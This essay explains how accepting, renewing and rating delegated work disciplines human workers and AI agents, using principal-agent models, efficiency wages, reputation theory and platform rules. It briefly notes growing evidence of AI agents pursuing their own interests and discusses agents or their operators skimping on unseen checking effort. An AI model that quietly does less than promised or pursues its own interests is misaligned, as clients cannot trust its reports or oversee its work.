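# How repeated decisions to accept or reject delegated work discipline human workers and AI agents

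## What a client decides when accepting delegated work

Delegation is handing a task to somebody else, together with enough authority to carry it out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes the transfer of responsibility in its definition, which distinguishes delegation from merely splitting a job into pieces. The client hands out the task and judges the result, and the worker does the task. Economists call them the principal and the agent, and have studied the problems between them since about 1970. The word "agent" is now also used in "AI agent", which means an AI system that carries out a task of several steps with little supervision. Either the client or the worker can be an AI system.

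Suppose a kitchen equipment wholesaler pays for a two-page report every Friday on competitors' prices. The worker can check each price on the competitors' websites, or reuse last week's figures and change a few. Both methods produce two tidy pages. The wholesaler knows the trade well enough to spot some of the stale prices, but will miss many. The wholesaler can't see which method the worker used and, at first, doesn't know whether this worker tends to check.

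### Acceptance, renewal and the public rating

When the report arrives, the client makes three decisions, which people tend to lump together as "being happy with the work". Acceptance is the decision to take this report and, usually, to pay for it. Renewal is the decision to commission next Friday's report from the same worker, and termination is the decision not to. The public rating is what the client tells other potential clients.

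Accepting a piece of work, rating it highly and hiring the worker again are separate decisions, and they often don't match. A client may accept a poor report because disputing a $50 charge would take more time than $50 is worth, then give it five stars to avoid a quarrel and hire someone else next time. Another client may reject one bad report from a worker who has been reliable for a year, but order the next one from the same worker without hesitation.

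The worker also stands to lose different amounts from each decision. If the client refuses a report, the worker loses at most one fee. If the client ends the relationship, the worker loses everything that later reports would have paid above the cost of doing them, which economists call a rent. Whether that prospect keeps the worker careful depends on the size of the rent and how much the worker values later income. A bad rating reduces income from clients the worker has never met, unless the worker can start again under a new name. A study that counts accepted jobs therefore measures something different from one that counts repeat commissions or star ratings.

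### Why paying for results is not enough

The client doesn't know the worker's ability or how much effort the worker made. Ability, or type, is a lasting trait, such as knowing the trade or having the habit of checking. Effort is the care that went into this particular report. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, places the uncertainty about ability before the hire and the uncertainty about effort after the work, when an employer still struggles to tell whether the employee did the job properly. Adverse selection is the standard name for the trouble of choosing among workers of unknown ability, and moral hazard is the name for the temptation to spare oneself effort that nobody sees.

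An obvious remedy is to pay only for good results, which sometimes helps a great deal. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a gold mine. A miner makes a $2,000 find with probability 2/3 by working hard and 1/3 by shirking; otherwise the find is worth $500. On a fixed wage, the miner shirks and the owner expects $1,000. With a $100 bonus for the larger find, the miner works hard and the owner expects about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

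The weekly report shows what the remedy costs. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a report is acceptable when the worker makes the effort, and *q*₀ the chance when the worker does not. The output is partly informative when *q*₁ is higher than *q*₀ but *q*₀ is above zero and *q*₁ below one: care helps, yet a careless report can pass and a careful one can fail. Suppose the client pays a fee *P* for an accepted report and nothing for a rejected one, and checking the prices costs the worker *c* in time. Effort raises the expected fee by (*q*₁ − *q*₀)*P*, so in a single week it pays the worker to check only if

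*P* ≥ *c* / (*q*₁ − *q*₀).

Suppose checking costs $20 and *q*₁ is 0.9. The fee must be at least $50 if half of careless reports pass (*q*₀ = 0.5), and at least $200, ten times the cost of checking, if 80% pass (*q*₀ = 0.8).

The problem of hidden ability also remains. At those fees, a worker who never checks a price still collects an average of $25 a week in the first case and $160 in the second, for almost no work. A fee high enough to make checking worthwhile also strongly attracts people who don't intend to check. The client could offer a lower fee and fine the worker for rejected reports, but that would shift more risk onto the worker, since even a careful worker fails one week in ten.

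The classic objection to paying for results is that it puts risk on the worker. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström 2016) lists three cases in which hidden effort costs the client nothing extra: luck doesn't affect the result, the worker doesn't mind risk, or some results prove shirking because a worker who made the effort could not have produced them. With the weekly report, luck does affect the result, no result proves shirking, and most people who live on their fees mind risk. Outside the three cases, the worker wants compensation for bearing the risk, and the client pays it.

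The client can easily count the prices in the report but can judge their accuracy only with difficulty. A fee per price would encourage the worker to spend less time checking and more time adding rows. Holmström shows that if two activities compete for the same hours and the client cannot measure the second at all, the best bonus on the first is zero. He cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where some managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The bank earned an estimated $2.6 million from those accounts and paid $185 million in penalties. He also notes that most employees are on fixed pay.

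### Learning from a run of accepted reports

A client who commissions a report every week has something that a one-off buyer lacks, which is a record. How much can the client learn from it? Suppose there are only two types of worker: a diligent type who always checks and a careless type who never does. The client starts at even odds. By Bayes' rule, each accepted report multiplies the odds that the worker is diligent by *q*₁/*q*₀, and each rejected one multiplies them by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). After *n* acceptances in a row the client's belief is *q*₁ⁿ / (*q*₁ⁿ + *q*₀ⁿ). With *q*₁ at 0.9 this gives:

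| Accepted reports in a row | Belief that the worker is diligent, *q*₀ = 0.5 | Belief that the worker is diligent, *q*₀ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 53% |
| 3 | 85% | 59% |
| 5 | 95% | 64% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 76% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Five weeks are enough in one case, while the other takes about half a year. The diligent worker is equally good in both cases, so the difference in time comes only from how often the client accepts careless work.

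The estimate of 25 weeks is optimistic, because a diligent worker who fails one week in ten has only a 7% chance of 25 acceptances in a row. The client needs about three acceptances to make up for one rejection if *q*₀ is 0.5, and about six if it is 0.8. With rejections included, a diligent worker needs an average of roughly 8 weeks to bring the client to 95% confidence when *q*₀ is 0.5, and roughly 80 weeks, or about a year and a half, when it is 0.8.

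Some tasks are much easier to verify than others. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs and formally verified code, which a client can check easily, with open-ended research, which calls for either a trusted worker or expensive oversight. In the example, good verification pushes *q*₀ towards zero. If only 5% of careless work passed, a single acceptance would raise the client's confidence in the worker from 50% to 95%. Extra information helps only if it also separates the types of worker, so the page count is worthless if careless workers also fill two pages.

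The calculation assumes that workers don't change, which is a serious flaw. Someone who checks every price for five weeks to win the client's trust, and then stops, has exactly the same record at that point as a diligent worker.

### How platforms arrange acceptance

Online freelance platforms have had to create procedures for accepting work, and on most platforms the worker gets paid if the client does nothing.

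On Upwork, the client of a fixed-price contract pays in advance, and the company holds the money for both sides in escrow until the client has reviewed the work, according to Upwork's *What happens to the money I deposit for future milestone payments?* Once the worker submits the work, the client has 14 days to approve it, ask for changes or request a refund, according to Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work*. If the client asks for changes, the 14 days restart when the worker resubmits. If the client requests a refund, the worker has seven days to answer or dispute the request. If the client stays silent, Upwork releases the money. Fiverr gives clients three days after delivery, or 14 for goods that need shipping, and lets them extend the review by up to five days at a time. After that, the order completes automatically.

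Platforms for very small tasks work in a similar way. Prolific sets automatic approval of study participants' submissions at day 21 (*Submission approval rules and timeframes*). Amazon Mechanical Turk, which dates to 2005 (TechRepublic, *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years*, 2026), let clients choose their own deadline. They could set it to zero and approve everything unread (Amazon, *HIT attributes*). When the platform closed permanently on September 30, 2026, clients had 30 days to judge the remaining work, and Amazon promised to automatically approve whatever they left (*Closure FAQs*, 2026).

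These deadlines protect workers from clients who take the work and vanish, but they also make the acceptance record less informative. Suppose the wholesaler reads only every second report and lets the rest go through on the deadline. The recorded acceptance rate then rises from 90% to 95% for a diligent worker, and from 50% to 75% for a careless one. An outsider who sees only the record now needs twelve or thirteen acceptances in a row to tell the two apart, instead of five. The platforms' advice on rejection also makes acceptance less informative. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* told clients to reject only workers who were "clearly putting in no effort", and Prolific's *How do I reject or return a submission?* describes a default limit on how many submissions a researcher may reject. Both rules are fair to honest workers who misread an instruction, but they also let a good deal of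 mediocre work through.

The platforms also link the three decisions that the client makes separately. On Mechanical Turk, acceptance directly affected a worker's access to other clients, because each worker had an approval rate and a client could admit only workers above a threshold, such as the 95% or above used as an example in Amazon's *Managing qualification types*. Upwork calculates a Job Success Score from the history of whole contracts. Upwork's *How is my Job Success Score calculated* gives the rough formula as successful outcomes minus negative ones, divided by all outcomes. If every contract counts as one or the other, a score of 90%, which Upwork calls excellent, means that one contract in twenty had a negative outcome. Long client relationships can raise the score, so renewal can improve a worker's reputation, which is what clients believe about the worker given the record they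 can see.

On Fiverr, freelancers and clients each see only part of that record. Fiverr asks clients for a public review and a private one that it never shows to the freelancer, presumably because people are franker in private. It also computes a success score for each freelancer relative to others in the same price range, but clients see only the freelancer's overall level, according to Fiverr's *Success score*.

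### When the worker is an AI agent

Suppose the wholesaler now gives the Friday report to an AI agent. The two information gaps remain. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed in the Coming Labor Markets* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) models them in the usual way, as an unknown type and an unseen action, and treats effort as computing power and other costs. For the price report, effort means opening more pages, checking figures twice and testing the result. The agent does not get tired of this work, but the operator, the company that runs the agent, pays for it, so the temptation to economise lies mostly with the operator. The operator's interest in its margins gives it a reason to economise even if the agent has no interests of its own. Evidence that AI agents pursue such interests is still limited, though growing, according to *Governing AI Agents*.

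An AI agent can also be copied. Zhang and colleagues point out that one agent can take on many jobs at once, limited mainly by the cost of computing. If 25 clients pooled their records, they could gather 25 accepted reports from an agent in one afternoon, as much evidence as a human worker provides in half a year. But this record applies only to a particular model with its instructions and computing budget, and the operator can change any of these overnight without renaming the agent.

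When a client rejects an AI agent's work, the operator, rather than the agent, can lose income, which may lead the operator to spend more on checking. The operator can also use the rejection in later training or rewrite the agent's instructions, which changes how the agent does future jobs. If the rejection goes into a record that the agent reads before its next task, the agent itself might respond to it. If none of these happens, the agent produces its next report by the same process as the last one.

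The pricing method determines who bears the loss when delegated work fails. Many AI services charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. The client then pays whether or not the work is any good, and Zhang and colleagues observe that such contracts reward needlessly long output. When the client pays by outcome, the operator bears the cost of failure. Fin, a customer-service AI agent, costs a business a monthly base fee plus $0.99 for each conversation it resolves, with no charge for failed attempts. At that price, extra computing that raises the chance of a billable outcome by ten percentage points is worth about ten cents to the operator.

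But the outcome that triggers the bill only partly shows whether Fin helped the customer. The business pays when a customer accepts Fin's answer, and a customer who asks for nothing further within 24 hours counts as satisfied. That includes a frustrated customer who leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a human. Fin cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, but if the customer gives up for good, the business still pays $0.99 and the billing record counts the failure as a success.

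## How the threat of losing future work sustains effort

Suppose the wholesaler has ordered the Friday price report for years, knows that the worker can do it well, and is unsure only about the worker's effort. The wholesaler then learns nothing new about the worker by rejecting a report, so rejection is useful only as a threat.

### The incentive condition

In the simplest arrangement, the client pays *w* for every report, good or bad, then orders another if the report is acceptable and ends the relationship if it isn't. Checking costs the worker *c*. Let *V* be the relationship's value to the worker at the start of a week, beyond what the worker could earn elsewhere. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the worker puts on next week's earnings. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the client stops ordering for unrelated reasons.

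A worker who checks the prices gets *w* − *c* today and keeps the job with probability *q*₁. A worker who doesn't check gets *w* and keeps the job with probability *q*₀. Checking therefore pays if

*c* ≤ δ(*q*₁ − *q*₀)*V*.

The left side is what the worker saves by being careless this week. The right side is the extra risk of losing the job, multiplied by what the job is worth from next week on. A worker who always checks has *V* = *w* − *c* + δ*q*₁*V*, which gives

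*V* = (*w* − *c*) / (1 − δ*q*₁).

Putting the two together gives the lowest pay that works:

*w* = *c* + *c*(1 − δ*q*₁) / (δ(*q*₁ − *q*₀)).

Suppose *c* = 1, δ = 0.9 and *q*₁ = 0.9. If half of careless reports pass, the worker will take care only if the job is worth at least 2.78 to them, and the lowest pay that achieves this is about 1.53. If 80% pass, the job must be worth 11.1 and the pay rises to about 3.11. If careful checking costs the worker $20 a week, the pay is $30.56 per report in the first case and $62.22 in the second. A client who hires for a single week and pays only for an accepted report would have to spend an average of $45 or $180 to get the same care. The prospect of future work therefore saves the client a lot of money, especially when careless work is hard to spot.

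Patience helps, but only up to a point:

| Discount factor δ | Lowest pay, *q*₀ = 0.5 | Lowest pay, *q*₀ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 12.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.53 | 3.11 |
| 0.99 | 1.28 | 2.10 |
| close to 1 | 1.25 | 2.00 |

Even a worker who cares about next year as much as today needs pay that more than compensates for the effort of checking. Careful reports still fail one week in ten, and a failure ends the job, so a careful worker keeps it for only ten weeks on average.

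Paying for care also has to be worthwhile for the client. Care raises the share of acceptable reports by 40 percentage points in the first case but by only 10 in the second. If the client could get a careless report for almost nothing, paying for care makes sense only if an acceptable report is worth at least about $76 in the first case and about $622 in the second. Many weekly price reports are worth $76 to somebody, but few are worth $622.

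### Paying only for accepted work

The client can get the same effort for less by combining the threat with payment by result. Suppose the client pays a fee *P* for an accepted report, but pays nothing and ends the relationship after a rejected one. A rejected worker now loses this week's fee as well as future work, so the condition becomes *c* ≤ (*q*₁ − *q*₀)(*P* + δ*V*). With *q*₀ at 0.5, the lowest fee that sustains effort is 1.375. The careful worker collects it nine times in ten, so expected pay falls from 1.53 under the threat alone to about 1.24. With *q*₀ at 0.8, expected pay falls from 3.11 to 2.52.

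Payment by result lets the client gain by lying. The client can read a good report, use the prices, reject the report as bad and keep the 1.375. If another equally good worker is easy to find, the client loses nothing later either. Under fixed pay, the same lie would save the client nothing, because the worker is paid either way.

Workers who expect a client to reject good work opportunistically will want compensation. Suppose the client rejects one in ten good reports to avoid paying for them. The chance of acceptance drops to 0.81 with checking and 0.45 without it, and the lowest fee that induces checking rises to about 1.65. The client then pays an average of 1.34 per report, more than the 1.24 an honest client pays. Cheating is therefore profitable only while workers don't expect it. The experiments with people described later examine how often clients cheat.

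### From brand names to unemployment

Economists applied this logic to firms selling products before they applied it to employees. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, considered firms whose customers discover a product's quality only after buying it. They assumed conditions that favor reputation, in which customers tell one another about bad products immediately and at no cost, and never forget. They also assumed that no court enforces the promise of quality.

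Even so, a firm will cheat if its price only covers the cost of producing good quality, because it loses no profit when customers leave. The price must include a premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money" paid by consumers, and the value of future premiums must exceed the one-time gain from selling poor quality. Customers who understand this will distrust a price too low to include the premium. In the example, a worker who offers to do the $20 of checking for $21 won't do it for long, if at all, because the job isn't worth keeping at that price.

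But a premium attracts competitors, who can't undercut it without losing credibility. Klein and Leffler argue that firms instead compete away the profit by spending money on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as an expensive sign or a logo. After paying for the sign, the firm earns only a normal return, but it still has something to lose. Klein and Leffler interpret advertising the same way, as evidence to customers that the firm has spent money on its name that it can't recover.

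The threat of losing future work sustains effort only if the two sides don't both know which sale will be the last. If they do, the firm will cheat on that sale. The sale before it then has no future business to protect, so the firm will cheat on that one too, and so on back to the first. Klein and Leffler note that uncertainty about when the sales will end can prevent this, which is why δ can include a chance of stopping each week but not a fixed final week. They also assume that a firm can't return under a new name.

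*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) applies the same reasoning to employment. Dismissal is no punishment if the worker can immediately find an equally good job. One firm can solve this by paying more than the others, but all firms have the same incentive, and when they all raise wages the advantage disappears. However, higher wages also reduce the number of people firms want to hire, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal a punishment again. Economists call pay set above the market-clearing level to sustain effort an efficiency wage.

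In their model the lowest wage that prevents shirking is

*w* = *b* + *e* + (*e*/*d*)(*s*/*u* + *r*),

where *b* is the unemployment benefit, *e* the cost of effort, *d* the rate at which the firm catches shirkers, *s* the rate at which jobs end for other reasons, *u* the unemployment rate and *r* the interest rate. Suppose effort costs 1 a year, shirkers last three months on average (*d* = 4), a fifth of jobs end each year for other reasons, interest is 5% and there are no benefits. The wage is then about 2.01 at 5% unemployment and 1.51 at 10%. As unemployment approaches zero, the required wage grows without limit.

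The strength of a client's threat to withdraw future work depends on how hard it would be for the worker to replace that client. A freelancer with a waiting list loses little when one client leaves. The same is true of an AI agent's operator who is short of computing capacity, since the next customer in the queue will take whatever capacity the departing client gives up.

Shapiro and Stiglitz object to replacing the threat of job loss with a deposit that workers lose if caught shirking, because the employer would then have a reason to allege shirking and keep the deposit. They make the same objection to wages that rise with seniority, because an employer can fire workers shortly before the higher pay begins. Paying only for accepted work has the same problem in a different form.

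Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) analyzes the client's temptation and the worker's together. A relational contract is an informal agreement that both sides keep only because they want the relationship to continue. If both can see whether a report is good, the client can promise a bonus for good reports and need not end the relationship over bad ones. As in a single week, the bonus must be at least *c*/(*q*₁ − *q*₀), which is 2.5 or 10 in the two cases. The client will pay it only if they would lose more by breaking the promise.

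With δ at 0.9, the future of the relationship is worth nine times its weekly surplus, which is what the two sides gain each week by working together rather than parting. For the promise of a bonus to be credible, the weekly surplus must therefore be at least 0.28 when half of careless reports pass, and at least 1.11 when 80% do. Noisier output requires a larger bonus, which is harder to promise credibly.

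### Why careful workers get dismissed

Under the fixed-pay arrangement, the client ends the relationship after an unacceptable report, even though the client can be sure that bad luck caused it. The pay was set to make checking the prices worthwhile, so the client knows that the worker checks them every week. In the example, a worker who always checks has a 0.4% chance of lasting a year.

A worker who expects to be forgiven has no reason to check their work. For the threat of losing future work to sustain effort, the client must be willing to carry it out even against a worker who has done nothing wrong. This is harder when a replacement needs a month of training than when replacing the worker costs nothing, so a worker who is expensive to replace may reasonably doubt the threat.

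Neither of the two older models includes this injustice, because both assume that careful work never fails (*q*₁ = 1). If it sometimes fails, diligent workers can be dismissed by mistake. In Klein and Leffler's market, a firm controls its quality exactly and nobody cheats in equilibrium. Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that firms catch only real shirkers, so diligent employees leave only for reasons unrelated to their effort.

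In *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, Fuchs (2005) studies work whose quality only the client knows, such as an analyst's report whose pages both sides can count but whose value only the boss knows. If the client fined the worker for bad work instead of ending the relationship, and kept the money, the client would have a reason to lie about the quality. The punishment must therefore hurt the worker without enriching the client, and Fuchs proves that this always destroys some of the value the two could have shared. He mentions baseball teams that fine their players and give the money to charity. Dismissal is also such a punishment if the client gains nothing from it.

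He also proves that, in this setting, the two sides can do no better than a constant wage, with no bonuses and no feedback until the worker is dismissed.

The expected loss from such a punishment is *c*(1 − *q*₁)/(*q*₁ − *q*₀). With the usual numbers, the loss is 0.25 if half of careless reports pass and 1 if 80% do. A very patient worker's pay exceeds the cost of checking by the same amounts. If *q*₁ were 1, the loss would be zero.

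Fuchs suggests that a client with two workers could instead hold a tournament, committing to pay a prize to whichever worker does better. The client pays the same prize whoever wins, so lying about the result saves no money, and nobody has to be dismissed. However, the wholesaler would have to buy two reports every Friday.

### Judging a batch of reports together

A client who judges each report on its own is worse off every week because of that 0.25. Roy Radner showed in 1985 that a patient client and worker can do much better with periodic reviews, in which the client looks at the total over a long period and punishes the worker only if it is suspiciously poor. Persistent carelessness still shows up in the total because luck tends to average out over many reports.

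*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) distinguishes the effects of a lower interest rate, more frequent decisions and faster reporting of results, which people usually treat as one. With perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate helps cooperation, but more frequent decisions and faster reporting hurt it when the interest rate is already low. Slower reporting can help because withholding information lets one threat of punishment deter carelessness in every period of the review.

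Suppose the wholesaler reviews four reports at a time and ends the relationship if two or more are unacceptable. The worker hears nothing in between. A careful worker fails such a review about 5% of the time. With *q*₀ at 0.5, the two rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Average time a careful worker lasts | Lowest pay, δ = 0.9 | Lowest pay, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss after any unacceptable report | 10 weeks | 1.53 | 1.28 |
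| Review four, dismiss after two or more unacceptable | 76 weeks | 2.72 | 1.24 |

Careful workers keep their jobs more than seven times as long, but whether the client also pays less depends on patience (δ). The job now has to be worth more to the worker, because a single careless report seldom decides the outcome and the punishment comes up to four weeks later. Pay rises steeply at δ = 0.9, but falls slightly at δ = 0.99 because the longer career more than provides the extra value.

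Withholding feedback between reviews helps sustain effort. A worker who learns that the first three reports were fine knows that the fourth cannot cause a dismissal, and won't bother checking it. A worker who learns that the first two failed has already lost the job, so the threat of losing it no longer motivates them. Platforms that ask clients to accept or reject each delivery within days make it difficult to withhold feedback, although a client can still accept each piece and decide about renewal later.

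Fuchs analyses a more extreme rule, under which the client can dismiss the worker only if every report in the batch was bad. He shows that the waste becomes negligible as both sides become very patient and the batches very long. But the rule requires the job to be extremely valuable. With three reports to a batch, the job would have to be worth more than 250 times the cost of checking one report. The result is better read as a proof that the waste can vanish in principle than as advice to a wholesaler.

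Batch review looks well suited to AI agents, which can produce a hundred reports in an hour, so the reviewer barely has to wait for a batch. But averaging over the batch evens out bad luck only if the failures are independent. If an agent misreads the same competitor's website every time, the same bad luck affects all hundred reports and does not average out.

### A market in which AI agents resell answers

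Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025) apply the condition directly to AI agents in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*. In their model, operators of AI agents buy answers from language model developers, check them to some extent and resell them to users. A user pays *p* per period and cannot see how much the operator checks. If an answer contains a hallucination, a false statement presented as fact, the user notices and leaves for good.

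Without checking, model *m* hallucinates with probability *h*₀. Checking effort *e* reduces this to *h* = *h*₀exp(−β*e*), where β measures how effective the checking is, and costs the operator *c*(*e*). The operator also pays the developer a fee *k* for each answer. Iyidogan and Ozkes require that

*c*(*e*) ≤ δ(*h*₀ − *h*)*V*, with *V* = (*p* − *k* − *c*(*e*)) / (1 − δ(1 − *h*)).

This is the same condition as for the Friday report, with *q*₁ = 1 − *h* and *q*₀ = 1 − *h*₀. Competition drives the price down until the condition only just holds. The operator keeps a markup above its costs, because without one, losing future work would not reduce its profit.

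Some users, such as lawyers and doctors, have a lot at stake, and others don't. Iyidogan and Ozkes conclude that effort and prices rise with the share of high-stakes users. In their numerical example, β is 0.7, checking costs *e*²/8 and δ is 0.95. Model A hallucinates 20% of the time and costs 0.05 per answer, while Model B hallucinates 13% of the time and costs 0.30. Operators use Model A and check more when high-stakes users make up less than 26% of the market, and they use Model B when the share is higher.

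The condition has an important mistake because it compares the promised effort only with no effort. That comparison works for the Friday report, where the worker either checks or doesn't. Here the operator can choose any level in between, and the first bit of checking takes the least effort and is the most useful, so the tempting way to cheat is to check somewhat less than promised.

For Model A with a promised effort of 1, the published formula gives a markup of about 0.19 and a price of about 0.36. At that price, a customer is worth 1.31 to the operator whether the operator keeps the promise or never checks anything, but 1.54 if the operator chooses an effort of about 0.55. A profit-maximising operator will choose that effort, and users who expected hallucinations 9.9% of the time will get them 13.6% of the time.

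For the promise to hold, the last bit of effort must be worth its cost:

*c*′(*e*) = δβ*hV*,

where *c*′(*e*) is the cost of slightly more effort. At effort 1 this requires a customer worth 3.79 and a markup of about 0.55, almost three times the published figure. The price doubles to about 0.72.

The correction changes some of the results. With Model A, the published formula lets effort rise to almost 2 before low-stakes users find the service too expensive, which is probably why the effort curve in the example flattens out at 1.97. Under the corrected condition, they stop using the service when effort reaches about 1.04. Model B is now the better choice for any mix of users, so there is no longer a switch between models at 26%. When almost all users are low-stakes, the operator does best to buy the cleaner model and check nothing. The general direction of the results is unchanged. High-stakes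 users never reduce the effort that the market supports, because they raise the value of accuracy without changing the markup needed for a given effort.

Iyidogan and Ozkes report that the hallucination rate falls below 0.02 at an effort of 1.97, which is also inconsistent with their model's formula. At that effort, the formula gives about 0.05 for Model A and 0.033 for Model B. Model A's rate would fall below 0.02 only at an effort of about 3.3.

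In practice, I would worry most about the assumption that users notice every hallucination. An operator doesn't lose a customer over a false answer that the user believes. If users noticed only half of the hallucinations, the markup at effort 1 would therefore rise from 0.55 to about 0.74, and low-stakes users would no longer buy at that effort level.

### When AI makes passable work cheap

AI also changes the problem for human workers, because a careless worker with a chatbot can produce something decent. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, study what this does to jobs. Their main model covers a single period. High effort always produces good output, and low effort produces it with probability *q*. The worker cannot be paid less than zero, so the firm has no way to fine a worker for failure. If high effort costs *c*ᴴ and low effort *c*ᴸ, the firm must pay at least

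(*c*ᴴ − *c*ᴸ) / (1 − *q*)

for good output to make high effort worthwhile.

Their central assumption is that AI makes both high-effort and low-effort work easier, but low-effort work more so. They base this on studies in which AI tools helped most with reaching an acceptable standard. The difference in difficulty between the two then grows, so sustaining high effort requires more pay, even though the work itself has become easier.

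Suppose a good report is worth $50 to the wholesaler, half of low-effort reports are good, and the worker has no other source of income. Careful work costs the worker $20 and careless work $8. The wholesaler can pay $24 for a good report and make $26, or pay a flat $8 for careless work and make an average of $17. Both sides lose if they settle for careless work, because the wholesaler makes $9 less and the worker only breaks even instead of coming out $4 ahead.

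Now suppose AI reduces the worker's cost to $18 for careful work and $2 for careless work. The wholesaler must pay $32 to sustain careful work, which leaves $18. Paying a flat $2 for careless work leaves $23, so the wholesaler switches to that. The worker loses the $4, and the wholesaler makes $3 less than before AI. Fahn and colleagues call the arrangement for careful work a good job and the one for careless work a bad job. The wholesaler would prefer that workers didn't have AI, but they can use a chatbot without telling the wholesaler, and at any given pay they are better off using it.

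This result is theoretical, and the paper doesn't test it on data. In repeated work with fixed pay, the threat of termination and the usual probabilities, the wider cost gap raises the lowest pay only from $26.33 to $26.44, because careful work has also become cheaper. A rise in *q*₀, the share of careless reports that pass, has a much larger effect. If AI raised it from 50% to 80% and left the costs unchanged, the lowest pay would go from $26.33 to $45.33.

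Fahn and colleagues note that modelling AI as a higher success rate for low effort would give similar results, except that firms would also get more good output. The wholesaler gets that benefit only if the reports are better. If a chatbot just makes stale prices look freshly checked, the wholesaler has to pay more for careful work and gets nothing in return.

Their policy advice is less robust. They argue that better alternatives for workers, such as more generous unemployment benefits, help preserve good jobs because firms can no longer get careless work so cheaply. Shapiro and Stiglitz found that benefits also make discipline more expensive, since dismissal hurts workers less. In the repeated arrangement with fixed pay, the two effects cancel out. If workers can get an extra dollar a week elsewhere, the pay for careful work and the pay for careless work both rise by a dollar, so the client's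 choice between them stays the same.

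## How clients learn a worker's ability, and how this can backfire

So far the wholesaler has known that the worker can do the job well. Now suppose the wholesaler isn't sure, and the worker knows this. Each report then affects both this week's pay and the wholesaler's opinion of the worker's ability, so the worker may change the work to improve that opinion. Whether this helps the wholesaler depends on what the worker has to do to look capable.

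### Imitating a diligent worker

The threat of losing future work fails if both sides know which report will be the last, because the worker then has no reason to be careful on that report, and so none on the one before it, and so on back to the first. In 1982 Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed that a little doubt about someone's character can prevent this. Their best-known example is a chain store that fights early competitors to scare off later ones. In the case of the price report, the client must believe there is a small chance that the worker is a committed type, who checks every price out of habit or principle, whether or not it benefits them. An ordinary worker caught skipping the checks would show that they are not this type and lose the client's trust for the remaining weeks. The ordinary worker therefore checks the prices too, until near the end.

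Fudenberg and Levine (1989, 1992) worked out how much a patient worker can secure this way. Suppose the wholesaler orders a report every week, relies on it only when careful work seems at least 50% likely, and can see afterwards whether the worker checked the prices. At first, the wholesaler thinks there is a 1% chance that the worker is the committed type. Whenever the wholesaler thinks careful work is less than 50% likely and then sees that the worker did check the prices, Bayes' rule more than doubles the probability that the worker is committed. This can happen at most six times, because six doublings take 1% past 50%, so a consistently careful worker who expects to send hundreds of reports loses little from those weeks of distrust.

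The result survives noisy output. In an example from Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, a worker faces a new client each period. The worker earns 2 for careful work that the client relies on, 3 for careless work that the client relies on, and 1 for careless work that the client ignores. Clients see only whether earlier work turned out well. If clients know that the worker is the ordinary type, even a very patient worker can average at most

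2 − (1 − *q*₁)/(*q*₁ − *q*₀).

With *q*₁ at 0.9, this is 1.75 if half of careless reports pass. If 80% pass, it is 1, no more than an untrusted worker gets. These values fall short of 2 by 0.25 and 1, the same loss that Fuchs found unavoidable when clients must sometimes punish careful workers for bad luck. If there is even a small chance that the worker is the committed type, a worker who is patient enough averages almost 2 in both cases. Reputation therefore adds most where careless work is hardest to spot, although the worker also needs more patience there because clients learn more slowly.

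In this example, a reputation for taking care slightly more than half the time is more profitable than one for perfect diligence. Clients would still rely on such a worker, who would average almost 2.5.

### Why good reputations fade

Fudenberg and Levine's bound applies to average earnings as calculated in the first week, when the distant future counts for little. Cripps and colleagues show that, in the long run, clients almost certainly find out that an ordinary worker is ordinary.

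One bad report hardly hurts a very good reputation. Suppose half of careless reports pass and the client is 99% sure that the worker is diligent. An unacceptable report lowers this to 95%. If the client is 99.99% sure, the same report lowers this only to 99.95%. The worker can then occasionally skip the checking with little harm to their reputation. But this raises the failure rate, and over enough reports the client can tell that the worker is skipping checks. If clients could see each lapse directly, rather than inferring it from noisy results, a single lapse would destroy the worker's reputation, and the worker could have good reason to avoid lapses forever.

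Clients who arrive late therefore get worse work than those who arrive early. They may also feel the safest, since they can see the longest record.

*Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) models a worker whose ability nobody knows, including the worker. Output is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Clients pay in advance for the output they expect, so working harder this week doesn't raise this week's pay. The worker's only reason to make an effort is that clients who see good output raise their estimate of the worker's ability and pay more later.

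In week *n*, the weight that clients give to the output of any one earlier week is

*h* / (*H* + (*n* − 1)*h*),

where *H* is the precision of their initial belief about ability and *h* is the precision of one week's output as a guide to it. Suppose the two are equal, so that the weight is 1/*n*, and the discount factor is 0.9. The reward for extra output then shrinks as the record grows:

| Week in which the worker produces an extra $1 of output | Present value of the resulting rise in later pay |
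|---|---|
| 1 | $1.56 |
| 10 | $0.53 |
| 50 | $0.15 |
| 100 | $0.08 |

The efficient reward would be $1, so beginners work too hard and veterans too little. Clients expect the beginners' effort and subtract it when estimating ability, so it doesn't fool them. But a beginner who worked less than clients expect would look less able than they are. Holmström compares this to a rat race. Heinsalu (2018) corrected some mathematical errors in *Managerial Incentive Problems* and found that the results stay qualitatively the same.

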